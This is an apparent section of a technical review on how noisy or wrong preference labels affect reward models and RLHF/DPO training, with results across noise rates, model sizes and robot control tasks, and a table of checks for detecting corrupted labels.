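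Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise, but the win rate fell below one half when the labels were completely random. The averaging argument predicts a steep fall as noise approaches 50 percent, since 100,000 labels are as informative as 16,000 clean ones at 30 percent noise but only 1,000 at 45 percent.

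Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: random flips, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and errors in the reward scores themselves. The last two cause errors mostly on close pairs, yet all three kinds did about the same harm at the same error rate. This is another reason to be cautious about Wu's result on close pairs.

Dropping pairs with small score gaps helped against the second and third kinds of noise but not against random flips. However, the researchers measured the gaps with the reward model that defined the right answers, and real developers don't have such a model.

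### Larger models

According to Wu, commercial reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and nobody seems to have repeated the corruption experiment at that scale. The closest test is an older one in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), which flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy mostly held up until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent. But with 30 percent flipped, one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 78.9 percent of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, less than the 350-million-parameter model's 88.6 percent. If the larger model's accuracy was 70 percent with no labels flipped, it would have fallen to 55 percent, close to chance. A version of the same model that had already been trained for chat kept 92.7 percent,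 so size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses.

In the tests by Im and Li, noise harmed the smaller of two Llama models most and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions least. The harm was smaller in models whose internal representations placed the two kinds of statement farther apart. For statements about removing safety precautions, the distance was 3.3 in the smaller model, 5.1 in the larger one and 7.2 in the instruction-trained version. Noise may therefore do more harm when a model can barely represent the difference it is supposed to learn.

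*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a modest effect. With 25 percent random label noise, average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. Completely random labels gave 53.2 percent, about chance, which suggests that the noise replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. If so, some of the replaced labels were still right by luck, and 25 percent noise reversed roughly 12 percent of all labels.

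However, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* that DPO's win rate fell greatly when only 10 percent of labels were altered. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO deteriorated rapidly when some pairs were more likely than others to have their labels flipped.

### Why some control tasks are more fragile

*B-Pref* (2021) found that training can be badly damaged when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a finding researchers often repeat. Its simulated teachers compared short clips of robots walking or handling objects. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE, one of the methods *B-Pref* tested. In the table, the walking tasks use a score of up to about 1,000, and the other two tasks use the success rate. The figures for correct labels come from a separate set of runs.

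| Task | Correct labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammering | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

When 10 percent of the labels were wrong, the four-legged robot's score fell by about half, but the score on the hammering task didn't change. Each score is an average of only five runs, which often differed widely.

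Three differences from Wu's setup probably explain the larger losses. First, the two-legged task used only 500 labels at the 10 percent error rate, compared with Wu's 160,800. Second, Cheng and colleagues describe 150 to 200 passes through the labels on that task, enough for a small network to memorise mistakes, whereas Wu made one pass. Third, the next clips to compare come from the robot's behaviour. If early labelling mistakes lead it to move badly, later comparisons are between two bad clips and are less informative.

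The measures differ too. Wu's accuracy measures only how often the better of two existing responses gets the higher score. A robot takes hundreds of actions in a row under the learned reward, so small errors can add up and make it fall. Gao and colleagues' win rate is in between, because it is based on whole answers that the trained model wrote.

An error rate also means something different when the labels come from real people rather than a simulation. Cheng and colleagues had five students with no robotics background each give 100 labels to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned consecutive backflips with the researchers' noise-resistant method. If 40 percent of labels were flipped at random, 100 labels would carry about as much information as four clean ones. The students' "errors"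 were therefore probably not random, and some may have been reasonable judgements that the experts' reward function didn't capture.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor alarm

Developers usually test a reward model on human choices held back from training. These choices come from the same annotators, using the same form, so they contain the same kinds of errors.

Random errors in the test labels make a damaged model look closer to a good one. If a share ε of test labels is wrong, a model that ranks a share a of pairs correctly gets a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so differences between models are multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Wu did not swap any test labels. If 30 percent of them had been swapped as well, the measured fall in accuracy would have been 1.8 points instead of 4.5.

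When labellers share a bias, the worse model can score higher on the test. In the earlier example where impatience with short answers reversed the majority, a model that wrongly ranks the long answer first would match 56 percent of the test labels, while one that ranks the short answer first would match 44 percent.

Even a high score may partly reflect the habits of one group of annotators. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1 percent of the pairs they saw, while the clean small model matched about 67 percent of the test labels. Each participant's answer is noisy, and the model may have learned the original annotators' biases along with their preferences, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it judges better than people.

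### Checks that could reveal the damage

Corruption is easy to detect when there is a clean model for comparison. Wu detected even 10 percent corruption by comparing five runs per condition. A comparison between single models detected it in 64 percent of trials at 10 percent corruption and in every trial at 20 percent or more. But developers rarely have a dataset known to be clean, and if they did, they would probably train on it.

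Another approach is to use a model to find suspicious labels, then reverse them and train again. *RLTHF* (2025) did this for 25 percent of HH-RLHF and 20 percent of a dataset of summaries, and training with DPO led to larger improvements with the reversed labels than with the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20 percent of pairs with the weakest preference strength hurt a reward model, and that reversing their labels helped.

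These results suggest that existing datasets contain enough wrong labels to harm the trained model. But reversing labels can also remove a minority's real preferences, and the test won't show this if the final judge shares the majority's taste.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a model trained on clean labels | Random errors in the training labels | A trusted dataset and extra training runs |
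| Collect several labels for each test pair | Random errors in the test labels, but not biases that annotators share | Three or more annotators per pair |
| Show the same pairs in another order or format | Context effects | New labels under both conditions |
| Test pairs such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one | A learned taste for length or confidence | Someone who can write the pairs and verify the answers |
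| Reverse suspicious labels and retrain | Wrong training labels | A second training run and an independent judge |
| Have new people compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's | Damage that appears only after full training | Annotators with time to check facts |

Some errors come from software rather than annotators. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed which response counted as preferred in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.
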